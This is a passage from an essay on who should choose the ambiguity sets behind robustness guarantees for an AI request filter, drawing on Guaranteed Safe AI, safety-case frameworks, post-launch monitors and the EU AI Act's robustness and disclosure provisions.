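Developers know which variables their system records, which inputs it handles badly and which updates they have planned, but they also want a low bound on the failure rate. A KL ball over kinds of request, a Wasserstein ball over the same kinds and a KL ball over kinds and outcomes can all cover Change A, with bounds of 1.77%, 2.81% and 3.9% respectively. A company that has promised a failure rate below 2% has a reason to choose the first, and can do so without publishing anything false.

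Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) find a similar weakness in European law, which leaves the choice of accuracy metric to the developer. A developer can therefore choose a metric that makes a model look more robust. Their analysis is legal, so it shows that developers can do this but not how often they do. Developers have some reason to avoid an implausibly narrow ambiguity set, since a failure just outside it would be embarrassing and perhaps expensive. This reason is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders who cannot trace it to the system.

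Domain experts know more about which changes are plausible. A doctor can say whether a hospital might double its testing, and someone who studies evasion can say how quickly a new disguise spreads. But their experience comes from past changes, and in the laboratory example of Thams and colleagues, expert review only removed shifts from the set. It would be safer to ask experts which changes to add before showing them the worst case and its effect on the bound. Even then, experts who know how likely a change is are not thereby entitled to decide that other people should bear the risk.

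Independent evaluators and regulators have no stake in a favourable bound, provided the developer doesn't choose and pay them. They can also apply the same set to several competing systems, which helps buyers because a bound of 1.5% over one set can't be compared with a bound of 2.5% over another. However, officials may be blamed more for approving a system that fails than for delaying a useful one, which gives them a reason to make the set too large. If a regulator required the set to cover every mix of the three tested kinds of request, the filter's bound would go back to a vacuous 30%.

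A common set also gives developers a fixed target, so they may improve performance inside it and neglect everything outside it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem for measurable substitutes for harm, which may match people's judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises for them. A regulator could keep some test shifts secret or change them from year to year, though this would make results harder to compare.

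The people exposed to failures have the strongest claim to be heard, because shifts left out of the set can harm them. Possible victims of harmful requests would favour a wide set, but users whose harmless requests the filter blocks might prefer a narrower one if the company would meet a wider guarantee by blocking more. Few people in either group could choose between KL and chi-squared divergence, but they could name changes that matter to them, such as more requests from people writing in a second language.

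No one party has both the knowledge and the standing to make the whole choice. A sensible division would have developers and experts propose the variables, the metric and the plausible changes, and independent evaluators test the proposal against past and constructed shifts. After hearing from the people exposed, a public body could then set the acceptable failure rate and the acceptable chance that the true distribution falls outside the set. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something close to this division for AI safety guarantees in general, but no source sets out this exact division for ambiguity sets.

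### World models and their uncertainty

*Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the risk criteria in the specification should ideally come from collective deliberation. For world models, they describe several levels of assurance, including one at which human domain experts fully audit the model. The public would therefore judge what is acceptable, leaving experts to judge what could happen.

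The world model must represent both uncertainty that people can express as probabilities and *Knightian uncertainty*, for which they have no reliable probabilities. Human behaviour is particularly difficult to represent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier could check the specification against every behaviour in the set. This set serves the same purpose as an ambiguity set, so someone must still choose which behaviours to include. Auditors can object to a missing behaviour, but they still need a rule for deciding when the set is large enough.

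A calculation in the proposal shows how much a safety guarantee can depend on one judgement about the world model's accuracy. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, and the verifier has proved that a policy is safe in the model, then the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With 100 steps, this lower bound is about 90% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, and about 82% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2%. With 1,000 steps, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1% gives only 37%. The proof is identical in each case, so an independent check of the proof would not reveal that $\varepsilon$ was set too low.

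Critics may object that the world is too complex to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down where others can dispute them, but it is no reason to think the developer's first version is right.

### Permitted conditions and how often they occur

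An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to work. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model is a collection of scenarios that specify the road layout, the weather, the time of day and the behaviour of other road users. Domain experts write some parts and the designers learn others from data. While the vehicle drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and maintains a smaller core of safety requirements under weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

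A list of permitted conditions has an advantage over most ambiguity sets, because the vehicle can act when it reaches the boundary. But the list doesn't limit how often each condition occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vehicle fails once per million miles on dry roads and ten times per million on wet ones, and that its domain includes both. If 10% of the test miles were wet, the measured rate would be 1.9 failures per million miles. A fleet that moved to a much rainier city could approach ten per million without leaving its domain. A guarantee for the whole domain would have to use the rate for the worst permitted condition, as Group DRO does for groups, or include a limit on the share of wet miles.

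Some changes are also hard to put on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate in the same domain is probably below one per million miles. (At 95% confidence, the limit is about three per million.) They add that this result might no longer hold if human drivers got used to automated vehicles and drove more aggressively around them. The roads and weather would still be within the domain, so detecting the change would require monitoring other drivers' behaviour.

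### Safety cases and change triggers

A safety case, the argument for deploying a system, applies only to a given context of operation, so someone has to decide what that context includes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assigns building the case to developers and system owners, and validating it to government bodies or accredited third parties. A registry stores the verified versions so that oversight bodies can compare systems and trace changes. If the case included an ambiguity set, the developer would propose the set but would not make the final decision on it.

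Many applications depend on a language model from another company, which may update it without the application owner's agreement. The owner and the validator might agree on a set for users' requests and still miss a change in the model itself. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes a whole-system approach. Under that approach, a bound for the request filter would be one piece of evidence in a safety case that also covered the model behind it.

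Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, propose a procedure for keeping a safety case valid after launch:

1. The developers look through the case for conditions that would undermine it if they changed, and build a monitor for each.
2. When a monitor raises an alarm, people assess how the change affects the case.
3. They then retrain the model, revise the affected parts of the case, or restrict where the system may operate.

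If a speech recogniser learned only from adults, its safety case assumes adult voices, and a monitor should flag any others. Picardi and colleagues do not expect to automate the second step, because it requires understanding why the monitor exists. The set therefore depends partly on who decides which alarms matter.

The choice of monitor matters too. In another of their examples, a safety case assumes that an object classifier has an accuracy of 0.87 and that the vehicle meets the object once every 10 hours. A monitor counts how often the classifier reports the object. If accuracy means the share of these objects that the classifier recognises, the classifier misses one about every 77 hours. If the objects then become twice as common and the classifier recognises half as large a share of them, the monitor's count stays the same, but the classifier misses one about every nine hours.

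Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers are often difficult to check during operation, because nobody has supplied the correct ones. They suggest comparing several sensors or using context. For instance, if GPS places a car on a British motorway, a detected 30 mph sign is probably a mistake. An evaluator reviewing a safety case should check whether its monitors could detect a Y|X-shift, not only a change in the inputs.

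### What the EU AI Act leaves open

The European Union's AI Act lets the developer, which it calls the provider, set the conditions of use. Article 3 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions. The Act's duties for high-risk systems are based on that definition.

In the European Commission's edition, *Article 9* requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and evaluate those that may arise from reasonably foreseeable misuse. After launch, they must use monitoring data to look for other risks. *Article 10* in the same edition requires their data to reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the intended purpose demands. The main rule on robustness, on the Commission's *Article 15* page, is that a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate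 level" of it throughout its lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples and manipulated training data.

None of these articles names a divergence, a ground cost or a radius. Article 9 requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but a provider could define its metric as accuracy on a single test set and never consider another distribution. The word "prior" is still useful because, if an outside body could verify when the provider chose its metric, the provider could not try ten ambiguity sets and publish only the one with the best result.

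The term "reasonably foreseeable" is hard to apply to some shifts. A company that runs a filter can foresee that instructions for disguising requests will spread and that people will reword blocked requests, which covers Changes A and C. Nobody could have described the new kind of request in Change B before it appeared, although anyone could have predicted that some new kind would appear. The Act does not settle whether a provider must prepare for a change that is foreseeable only in this general sense.

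The robustness rule does not apply yet. According to the *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers products that EU safety laws already regulate.

Technical standards may narrow the provider's freedom before then. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for planning them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the Commission finds that a standard accurately reflects the Act, it can give that standard "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a system following it meets the corresponding requirements. On its page *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body DIN lists the relevant document's part on accuracy and robustness as a draft. If the final standard names a method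 for measuring robustness to shift, the committee that wrote it will have made much of the choice of ambiguity set for the European market. Otherwise the choice will remain largely with providers.

### What a certificate should disclose

The Act already requires some disclosure to *deployers*, the organisations that use a system. Under the European Commission's *Article 13* text, the instructions must give the system's accuracy and robustness, the metrics for its accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them. They must also list any changes to the system the provider determined in advance and, where appropriate, describe the test data. A provider might try to comply with a general warning that performance may fall on unusual requests, but a deployer could not tell from this whether the guarantee covers Change A.

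A certificate over an ambiguity set needs more detail. The table shows what the company could publish for its filter. No law or proposal discussed here requires the full list, which is inferred from the many cases in which two sets with similar labels covered different shifts.

| Item | Entry for the filter |
|---|---|
| Variables | The shares of ordinary, borderline and disguised requests. The failure rate of each kind stays at its tested value. |
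| Metric | KL divergence of the new mix from the test mix, with natural logarithms |
| Radius | 0.041, enough for disguised requests to rise from 1% to 5% in place of ordinary ones |
| Nominal data | 10,000 test requests, about 100 of them disguised, with the dates of collection |
| Bound | 1.77%, if the tested failure rates are exact |
| Evidence for coverage | The largest of 19 earlier monthly shifts was 0.03. All of them came before the filter's launch. |
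| Excluded shifts | Any new kind of request, even at 1% of traffic; rewording that makes the filter fail on more disguised requests |
| Choice of set | Who chose it, whether they had already seen the bound, and when the certificate expires |

For a Wasserstein set, the company would publish the ground cost instead of the divergence. It would also publish the distances between some example pairs of requests, so that readers could judge those distances for themselves.

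The entry for the nominal data is important because a reader who saw only the total of 10,000 tests would not know that just 100 of them were disguised requests. With so few, a measured failure rate of 30% has a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 39%. At 39%, the overall failure rate after Change A would be 2.2%, above the 2% limit that the company wants to certify. If the company tested 1,000 disguised requests and again measured 30%, the upper end of the interval would be about 33%, and the overall rate after Change A would then be about 1.9%, below the limit.

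Publishing the excluded shifts could help attackers, who would learn where the guarantee stops. The company could reduce this risk by publishing only broad categories, such as "reworded disguised requests", and giving the working examples only to evaluators and regulators. Withholding the categories too would do more harm than publishing them, because deployers would rely on protection they don't have.

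A company might also use the list as a disclaimer, excluding every awkward change and advertising the resulting low bound. An evaluator could discourage this by asking for a measured failure rate beside each excluded change that testers can reproduce. For example, testers could reword a few hundred disguised requests before launch and run them through the filter. If it failed on 60% of them, the company would have to print that figure next to its 1.77% bound.
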